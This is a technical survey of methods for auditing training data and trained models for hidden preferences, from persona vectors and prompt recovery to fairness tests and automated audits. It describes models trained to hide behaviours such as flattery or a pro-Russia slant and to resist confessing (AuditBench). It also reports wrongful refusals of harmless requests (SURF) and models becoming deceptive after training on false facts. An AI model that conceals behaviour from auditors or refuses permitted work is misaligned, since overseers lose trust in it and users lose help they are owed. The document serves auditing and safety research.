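The 32 features in Movva and colleagues' method captured, on average, 67% of a reward model's improvement over random guessing. The rest could come from features that nobody named or from combinations of features that a weighted sum can't represent. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) extends this kind of audit to AI judges and provides evidence for combinations. Methods that used the judge's choices to find features predicted those choices much better than methods that used only the answers, which suggests that the relation between text differences and judgements is not a simple sum.

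*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* estimates how much of people's predictable preference written criteria fail to capture. It compares models trained directly on text with models that see only scores on written criteria, using 317 million real-world judgements such as upvotes, paper acceptances and merged code. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in the fields where preferences were hardest to put into words, which included creative writing and peer review. The estimate allows for criteria that the search failed to find. The share that written criteria missed tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement. Preference datasets pool many raters, so auditors should expect models to learn some preferences from them that written criteria do not capture.

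### Raters as the hidden attribute

Developers also need to know whether a preference in the data comes from who the raters were. A rater's group cannot favour answer A on its own, because it is arbitrary which answer gets the letter A. It can only change how much a feature counts. For one feature, the regression becomes

P(A beats B) = σ((β + δg)Δf)

where g is 1 for raters in the group and 0 for everyone else, and δ is the difference between the groups' weights.

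Movva and colleagues used a version that gives each rater a separate weight, and found that raters in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed most about paragraphs and bulleted lists. Lists won by a wide margin overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo all labelled another dataset, MultiPref. Findeis and colleagues found that experts had the weakest preference for verbosity, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32, compared with 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo.

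Collecting more labels averages out raters' individual quirks but not a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stressful working conditions could create such a bias. If distressed raters provide half the labels and choose the more comforting of two answers 60% of the time, while other raters choose it 50% of the time, comforting answers will win 55% of comparisons however many labels the developer buys. Shared conditions also make additional raters less informative. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, 100 raters provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The argument is sound, but the paper is a proposal and does not measure the size of the effect.

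Ratings can differ between demographic groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

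Some kinds of judgement vary little between demographic groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports about 23,000 judgements by 550 raters on how to act in everyday scenarios. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a given trait.

### Whether raters' traits reach the model

Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups. Because all the raters judged answers from the same pool, differences between copies are unlikely to come from the topics. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. On emotional awareness, copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and copies trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those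 trained on Black raters'. In each comparison, the copies trained on the more lenient group's ratings were more toxic or less emotionally aware, perhaps because that group marked fewer answers down.

These are stated preferences, since the raters scored toxicity and emotional awareness directly. Ali and colleagues also tested whether a group's ratings of one quality changed the other, which is more relevant here, and found no significant effect. But their experiment could easily have missed one. Training on toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24.3 points and raised emotional awareness by 6.8, so about 28% of the change carried over. If the gap between men and women carried over at the same rate, it would add only about one point to emotional awareness.

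Two studies of PRISM raters also found that the choice of raters matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 raters to match the US population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They compared the resulting models against 75 principles written by a separate representative panel of Americans. Models trained on the selected raters' preferences ranked above models trained on everyone's, and the advantage grew with model size.

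*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on ratings from seven countries, one country at a time. Average accuracy at predicting the preferences of other raters from the same country rose from 58.6% to 62.1%, although it fell for South Africa. Some of the gain may come from learning what PRISM conversations look like, which the models could learn from any country's ratings. PRISM includes conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, so in both studies the raters could express their opinions directly.

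A stricter test would train only on neutral conversations and then ask about politics. In one small, exploratory experiment, researchers trained separate copies of a half-billion-parameter model on neutral PRISM pairs from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico, with about 600 pairs per country. They compared the copies' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the copies' advantage in matching their own country's opinions ranged from −0.033 to +0.022, and none of the differences was statistically reliable. The copies differed in a few habits of style, such as the use of colons, but a classifier could tell the US copy's writing from the UK copy's only 53% of the time. The researchers warned that the datasets were small, that they had tested only one base model, and that random differences between training runs could hide an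 effect.

This result rules out only a large effect in that setup. OLMo 3 needed at least 75,000 pairs to acquire its full sycophancy, more than 100 times as many as each country supplied. Larger neutral samples would be hard to assemble, because few public preference datasets describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM does. PRISM's raters also chose their own prompts, so even a clear difference between countries could reflect what people asked about rather than how they judged the answers. Showing every group the same pairs, as Ali and colleagues did, would largely remove that explanation.

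## Scoring examples with the model's own probabilities and activations

An auditor can use a model to score the examples when a list of named features fails, as it does on number sequences. Before any training, the auditor runs the model on the data and records its internal activations and the probability it gives each answer. Developers can do this with any model they train, but outsiders generally need a model with open weights.

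### How much an instruction raises an answer's probability

The log-probability contrast takes an example's alignment with a trait, from the log-linear account, and uses it as an audit score:

contrast = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

As before, p is the prompt, r is the training answer and s is an instruction that describes the trait, such as "You love owls". The auditor runs the model over the prompt and answer with the instruction, runs it again without the instruction, and subtracts the second result from the first. The model doesn't generate any text, so testing one trait requires two passes over the data, and each further trait requires one more.

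Suppose a teacher continued a list with three numbers:

| Number | Probability without the instruction | Probability with it | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 | 1.0% | 1.1% | +0.095 |
| 982 | 2.0% | 1.8% | −0.105 |
| 120 | 0.5% | 0.6% | +0.182 |
| Whole answer | | | +0.172 |

The instruction makes the whole answer about 19% more likely, a Bayes factor of 1.188 (1.1 × 0.9 × 1.2). If half of all answers came from a teacher with the instruction and half from the same model without it, the probability that the owl-loving teacher wrote this one would rise from 50% to only 54%.

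An average over many answers is more informative. Suppose 400 answers have an average contrast of 0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√400, or 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. The average is clearly positive, even though the standard deviation is five times as large. This calculation assumes the answers are independent, so the auditor should first merge near-copies.

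A positive average is easiest to interpret when the scoring model also wrote the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that the teacher's answers have the highest expected log-probability under the system prompt the teacher had. The average contrast should therefore be above zero if the teacher had the instruction and below zero if it had no instruction. The proof assumes that nobody filtered the answers.

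The signal can be large. The same paper reports log-probabilities for number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The average per token (a word, part of a word or digit) was −0.523 with no system prompt and −0.410 with the teacher's instruction. That difference of 0.113 per token makes a 20-token answer almost ten times as likely with the instruction as without it.

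But much of this contrast may have nothing to do with animals. One search for any string of tokens that fitted the data produced gibberish with an average of −0.452, which is 63% of the way from the average with no prompt to the average with the teacher's instruction. With such gibberish as its system prompt, the model named the teacher's animal in 9% of answers, compared with 4% without a prompt. An auditor should therefore compare the owl instruction with the same instruction about other animals. If the average contrast is 0.08 for owls and between 0.05 and 0.09 for twenty other animals, the auditor has no particular reason to suspect owls. This comparison matters even more for text by people or unrelated models, because zero is not a natural dividing line for such text.

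For a preference pair, the auditor subtracts the rejected answer's contrast from the preferred answer's:

pair score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁺ | p)] − [log P(r⁻ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

If an instruction to flatter the user raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 0.5 and of the rejected answer by 0.3, the pair's score is the difference, 0.2. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this score to select ordinary-looking pairs that instilled a trait, so it can find data that changes a model's behavior. Long answers can build up a high score from many tiny changes, so the method adjusts for length before ranking the pairs.

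Ranking can still fail, as it did on OLMo 3's preference data, possibly because every pair leaned towards sycophancy by a similar amount. In that case the average score would still be positive, so the average is worth testing first.

### Projecting the data onto persona vectors

An auditor who has a trait in mind can also look for it in the activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), prompted a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to suppress it. The difference between the two sets of activations is a persona vector, much like the steering vectors for favourite animals. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors extracted early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 still steer the fully post-trained model, so an auditor may be able to use one vector at several stages of training.

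To score a training example, Chen, Arditi and colleagues calculate its projection difference. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write it as

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, a stands for the activations at one layer, y is the training answer, and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt x. If the training answer has a projection of 2.1 onto a malice vector and the model's own answer has 1.8, the example scores 0.3. The subtraction removes whatever the model would have written anyway. Kowal and colleagues also test a cheaper score, the vector filter, which leaves out the model's own answer and uses only v · a(x, y).

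The vector filter took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds because the model had to write its own answers. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each example would change the trained model's behaviour, took 1,161 seconds, not counting a compute-intensive preparatory step. Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference as a rough approximation to an influence function. One of the terms they drop describes how a change learned from one text carries over to another. That term could be the most important one for an unstated preference, which shows up on prompts unrelated to the training data.

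Their experiments suggest that it is. They built datasets in which half the examples were ordinary and half were misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or flawed mathematics. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. Both vector scores worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the malice they cause. For flawed mathematics, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

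The vector filter did better on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100, and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8. Some of this reduction in malice may come from using less data, since the malice score generally rose with the amount of data.

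In most of these datasets, a careful reader could have spotted the bad examples. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested persona vectors on data without harmful content. For each of 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B knew, they produced two datasets that asserted the same false version. For the first, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training. Models trained on either dataset repeated the false fact, but for 11 of the 12 facts, those trained on the first dataset gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

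Filters that read the text found almost nothing. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. On persona vectors, both false versions scored higher for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than matched datasets of true facts. But the two false versions had similar scores on all eight vectors that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried, including malice, so the scores could not predict which dataset would do more damage. The vectors also cover only the traits that someone chose in advance.

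### Screening many features at once

Researchers using a sparse autoencoder don't have to choose traits one by one, because the autoencoder divides activations into thousands of features. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used one to screen preference data, as Movva and colleagues had, and then trained a model to check the screen's predictions.

They first group features that tend to be active together, such as those for religious texts. They also sort the preference pairs into topics, using the features of both answers and ignoring which answer won. Within each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. They average these values over each group of features, then compare topics:

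Δ = average within the topic − average outside it

Suppose refusal features average −0.20 in pairs about weapons and −0.05 in other pairs. Then Δ is −0.15, so the labels discourage refusals more strongly when the topic is weapons. Taking the difference removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer answers, but it would also remove a hidden preference that was equally strong in every topic.

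Bhalla and colleagues keep only results that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. This check is lenient, because a result due to chance would pass it half the time, but they also calculate a test statistic and an effect size.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the screen to Dolci, the preference data released with OLMo 3, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it. The predicted changes in feature groups accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). Another version, which looks for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of only 0.58. They attribute the lower figure partly to the rarity of each kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

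The screen indicated that Dolci teaches models to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe after training. The screen also helped the researchers find more specific habits, including going along with users' speculative physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics.

The R² of 0.9 supports only a narrow conclusion, because preference training is supposed to make a model's answers resemble the preferred ones, and the researchers measured both the prediction and the outcome with the same autoencoder, on prompts from the same dataset. If training also changed something the autoencoder has no feature for, the change would not have lowered the score.

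### Simulating training with the data's average activation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict a trained model's answers without training it. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, has three steps:

1. Run the untrained model over each training example and record its hidden state, meaning its activations, at the last token of the text in every layer.
2. Average these hidden states over all n examples: h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n.
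3. Ask the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of the average to its activations, a′ = a + αh, and count how often the answers name the suspected favourite.

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Wang and colleagues tested the method on data from teacher models with a preference for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had already screened the data to remove anything related to the teacher's favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite, as a percentage.

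| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training on the teacher's data | After training on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 9.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Wang and colleagues treat changes below a threshold as no change, so three figures in the last column match those in the first. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both scored zero on all four datasets, even though the judge's instructions explained subliminal learning. Injecting random features instead of the data's average gave rates of 0.2% to 1.7%, so random features alone do not produce the predicted rises.

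The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but predicted a rise of 12.6 percentage points when the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply.

The New York rate also collapsed after training on ordinary data, so the teacher's preference probably did not cause the collapse. The teacher's data left the rate 2.6 points higher than this control did. But the method also failed to predict the collapse on ordinary data, where it found no notable change for any of the four favourites.

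Wang and colleagues did find a trace of the preference in the New York data. When they translated the model's hidden states into word probabilities, "New York City" was more likely when the model read the teacher's data than when it read ordinary data, especially towards the end of a text. In the terms used for lending, the data had proxy capacity, but that was not enough to predict the trained model's behaviour.

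Wang and colleagues set α in a way that makes their results look better than an auditor could expect. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor cannot tell which result is best without knowing the outcome. Choosing the highest of several noisy rates would also tend to predict a rise where there is none. The predicted rate depends heavily on the strength. With an average taken from four of the Reagan examples, it was 15.6% at a strength of 1, 17.6% at 2, and zero at 3, where the model's answers became nonsense.

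Using 256 examples instead of four hardly changed the Reagan predictions (16.6% at a strength of 1 and 17.6% at 2). This is odd if each example carries only a faint trace, because an average of four should be very noisy. Wang and colleagues say four examples were enough partly because every example came from the biased teacher, and they expect mixed data to be harder. If only 5% of the examples came from that teacher, the trace in the average would be about one twentieth as strong.

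They also predicted how often the model would give unsafe answers to prompts designed to break its safety training. The rate before training was 40.75%.

| Training data | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

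All four predictions had the right direction, but the first is doubtful. Adding the data's average at a strength of 2 raised the rate to 47.25%, but subtracting it at the same strength also raised it, to 48%. The disturbance itself may have weakened the model's refusals, whatever the data contained. For the instructions without safety topics, only adding the average raised the rate, which is better evidence that the data mattered.

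Results on other models were also mixed. For Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted that 23.2% of answers would name pandas, but the actual figure was 63.4%. The method does use less compute than fine-tuning, taking between 10% and 27% of the GPU time across two models and two datasets. It may be worth running to warn that a dataset could shift a particular preference, but the predicted percentages are not reliable enough to replace training and testing a model.

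### Recovering an instruction from the data

The log-probability contrast tests an instruction that the auditor has written. SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), the search for a best-fitting system prompt in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, doesn't require the auditor to suspect anything in particular. It can't try every possible sentence, so it starts with numbers and turns them into text:

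1. Put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go. Leave the model's weights unchanged and tune the vectors until the model predicts the training answers as well as possible.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, so that it puts the vectors into words.
3. Build up the prompt one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, generate 16 continuations for each of four drafts, then keep the four that best predict a sample of 256 training examples.

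One run takes about 1.5 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. SALVE used number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats to recover a prompt that described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven other prompt-search methods never named it in 20 runs each. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini saw examples from the data and proposed 400 prompts per run. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples complete prompts and keeps the best, also succeeded 18 times. The important step therefore seems to be asking the model to put the tuned vectors into words, not searching sentence by sentence.

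SALVE also works on preference pairs. The researchers ran it three times for each of five models, on the subsets of Tulu 2.5 they had selected for sycophancy or misalignment. A language model then read each recovered prompt and guessed how training on the data would change a model's behaviour. For almost all the models, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that led to mostly correct guesses. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did.

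An auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to decide which of the three runs to believe. The prompts can also contain invented details. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a promise to give only compliments, then a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs". Running SALVE several times and keeping only what recurs would help, as would comparing the prompts with ones recovered from random data.

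SALVE has an advantage over Manipulating Data Features because its developers tested it on mixtures of a biased teacher's data and unrelated data, and it could still recover the trait. But all their main tests used data built to contain a hidden trait. They also warn that a single prompt may describe only a dataset's most prominent effects. In an ordinary post-training dataset, those would often be effects the model's developer intended, such as a helpful tone, and the prompt might omit a faint unstated preference.

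### Combining an open search with a targeted test

The methods differ in how much the auditor has to know beforehand:

| Method | Does the auditor have to name the trait? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability contrast | Yes, in an instruction | Two passes over the data, plus one for each further trait |
| Persona-vector projection | Yes, to extract the vector | 57 to 142 seconds per 1,000 examples |
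| Autoencoder screen | No, but the autoencoder needs a matching feature | One pass over the data, plus clustering |
| Manipulating Data Features | Not to average the data, but yes to write the test questions | About 450 to 710 seconds per dataset |
| SALVE | No | About 1.5 GPU-hours per run |

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular trait can run SALVE or an autoencoder screen on half of the data, then use the log-probability contrast to test each suggested trait on the other half. Using separate halves protects against a prompt that fits the first half by chance. A prompt can still fit the second half for reasons unrelated to the trait, as the gibberish fit examples outside its own search, so the auditor also needs to compare matched instructions. If SALVE suggests a love of owls, the owl instruction should have a clearly higher average contrast on the second half than the same instruction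 about eagles, cats or dogs.

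## Testing the trained model for unequal outcomes

Scores calculated from the data only predict what a model will learn, and some of those predictions were badly wrong. An auditor can also train the model and look at its answers. Discrimination law has a similar test, called disparate impact, which compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. This comparison can reveal a gap without identifying its cause, which could be a postcode, a pointless job requirement or a prejudiced manager.

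### The four-fifths rule

The best-known version of the test comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the law firm Seyfarth describes as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) longstanding framework for evaluating hiring tests. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 counts as evidence of disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the procedure is job-related.

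Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 100 of the men (50%) and 35 of the women (35%). The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.70, so the employer fails the test. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap this large would arise about once in 70 times if hiring had nothing to do with sex.

A smaller employer hires 10 of 20 men and 3 of 10 women. Its ratio of 0.60 looks worse, but an employer that picked 13 of these 30 people at random would choose three women or fewer 26% of the time. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80, which passes.

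In large samples, the rule can miss a real difference. If an employer hires 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, although chance could not plausibly explain a gap of 1,000 people. Under the guidelines, a difference within the rule's limit can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small.

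The rule's result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a bank's fraud filter freezes the accounts of 1% of one group and 3% of another. The shares of accounts left open are 99% and 97%, and their ratio of 0.98 easily passes, even though people in the second group are three times as likely to lose access to their money. This matters for language models because the outcome that worries an auditor is usually rare.

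### Comparing a model's answers

The auditor compares a language model's answers, because it has no applicants whose outcomes could be compared. The auditor can compare answers from before and after training, or one model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, such as a name.

Suppose an auditor writes 400 pairs of messages from job seekers and counts how often the model recommends a management job.

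| | Recommended with the cue | Not recommended with the cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended without the cue | 180 | 55 | 235 |
| Not recommended without the cue | 25 | 140 | 165 |
| Total | 205 | 195 | 400 |

The model recommends management in 58.75% of its answers without the cue and 51.25% with it. The ratio is 0.87, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. But the gap is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 to 11.8, so the cue almost certainly matters. Pairing the prompts narrows the interval, which would run from 0.6 to 14.4 if the auditor treated the two sets of answers as unrelated. The model gave the same recommendation both times in 320 pairs, so only the other 80 show the direction of the cue's effect.

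Matched prompts alone cannot show that fine-tuning caused the gap. If the gap was 5 points before fine-tuning and 7.5 points after, only the increase of 2.5 points could come from the new data. With 400 pairs for each model and similar uncertainty in both, the interval around that increase runs from about −3.6 to 8.6, so the auditor couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had changed the gap at all. Halving the interval would take four times as many pairs.

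Ratios mislead most when a behaviour was rare before fine-tuning. Suppose a model insults the user in 1 of 10,000 answers before fine-tuning and in 4 of 10,000 afterwards. The observed rate has quadrupled, but there are only five insults. Even if fine-tuning had no effect, five insults would be split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. If the count before fine-tuning is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the true rate may still be above zero. For example, a model that insults the user in 0.3% of answers has about a 5% chance of producing no insults in 1,000 answers.

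The auditor should report both rates, an interval for the difference between them, and the number of answers that difference represents. For a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day, even a rise from 0.01% to 0.04% in the rate of insulting answers means 3,000 more of them daily.

### The legal position in the United States

Several federal agencies are pulling back from disparate impact. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule dropped the test for consumer credit on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported a retreat by the Federal Trade Commission in August. The EEOC plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.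 The proposal had gone to the White House for review by 20 October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act.

The CFPB's reason is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The Justice Department went further in June and concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. OPM, the office that manages federal personnel rules, relied on that opinion when it removed the guidelines from its regulations in July. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC has explained very little about its own plan.

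In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, objects that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. She argues that the legal test should still include whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Her objection is especially strong for proxies that a model learns by itself, because the new credit rule bans neutral criteria only when a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a group.

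Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under state fair lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act, as Cooley points out. In 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations the same year.

### The same message in two dialects

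Developers train models to answer direct questions about race carefully, so those answers may reveal little about how a model treats people. Matched-guise testing avoids direct questions. Linguists developed it by playing recordings of one bilingual speaker in two languages to listeners who thought they were hearing two people. Because the speaker was the same, any difference in how listeners judged the recordings had to come from the language.

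In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues showed five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the same messages in African American English and Standard American English, then measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. The models linked the African American English versions to words such as "lazy" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more positive descriptions. A dialect can therefore act as a proxy for race even in a model that gives acceptable answers about race itself.

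Dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. The acquittal rates were 31.3% and 37.9%, a ratio of 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

Training on human feedback improved the models' answers to direct questions but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect. Two studies from 2025 suggest why. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues) found that training a model to be unbiased can increase its implicit bias. In ambiguous contexts, the trained models were less likely to represent race internally, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire and colleagues) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average for text in African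 American English and often scored the mainstream version higher. A developer who used such a reward model could pass on a preference between dialects to the model being trained without including any examples about race.

Developers have since replaced the models in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, so an auditor should repeat the test on current models rather than rely on the old rates. Adding a third version of each message with ordinary spelling mistakes would also help show whether the model is just reacting to unconventional writing.

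### Searching for an unknown cue

A matched-guise test works only if someone already suspects that dialect affects the model's responses. SURF, the automated search that Murray and colleagues built, searches for the cue. The auditor describes a failure, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and SURF looks for prompts that cause it. It doesn't need access to the model's weights.

SURF starts with short descriptions of the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and repeats three steps:

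1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five of the descriptions.
2. The model under audit answers them, and a judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 indicate unambiguous failures.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and gives each description a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that used it. Descriptions with more weight appear more often in the next round.

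For example, if "mentions a payment" appears in kept prompts that scored 90 and 80, its weight is 170. A description that appears only in a prompt that scored 85 is half as likely to come up in the next round.

This process found some odd behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request, apparently because the code contained the words "invoice" and "voucher". GPT-5.1 turned a list of things to do in different kinds of weather into Python code. For each model and behaviour, the table shows the percentage of SURF's final 75 outputs that broke the rubric.

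| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
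| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

At its typical settings, SURF runs 15 searches in parallel for 5 to 15 rounds each and chooses the 75 outputs from between 27,000 and 81,000 attempts, so these figures don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF could fill its list with wrongly refused requests. A normal user could encounter such a refusal once in a hundred requests or once in a million, and the result would be consistent with either.

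Comparisons between models are more informative, but they also need care. SURF found far fewer wrongful refusals in Opus 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that such refusals are harder to trigger in Opus 4.5, but a low figure can also mean that the search missed them. Tülu 3's figures may be high partly because SURF built its prompts from descriptions of Tülu 3's training data.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether the failures would recur. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the search for unneeded mathematics, the average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. The cues therefore do affect these models' answers. To estimate how much the cues matter in practice, an auditor would have to count how often each one appears in a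 random sample of users' prompts.

### Investigating without a named failure

SURF finds unexpected cues for a failure that the auditor has described. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent can identify a behaviour that nobody has described to it. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 versions not to confess.

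The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. In each run, it could question the model under audit, set that model's system prompt and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
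| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three tools did no better than ordinary questions. One reason is that the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

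The second tool in the table is especially useful for cue-triggered behaviour. One group of models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by asking ordinary questions. When it made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote as users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the cue. With this tool and the helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another.

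The agent can also misinterpret good evidence from a tool. Some models became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and although Petri's summaries described this directly, the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Petri's default scenarios also mostly involve sabotage and other high-stakes situations, so its transcripts sometimes distracted the agent from milder habits it would otherwise have found.

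The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from descriptions and then received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then received training that explicitly penalised confessions. For that type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary questions, and most lowered it.

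These percentages may not apply to unstated preferences. In AuditBench, the training data showed or described the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think this could make it easier to find than a behaviour that emerged more diffusely. But a model that picked up a preference by accident usually hasn't been trained to hide it. A more capable investigator might also do better than Haiku 4.5, particularly at deciding which tools to use.

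### Comparing a model with its earlier version

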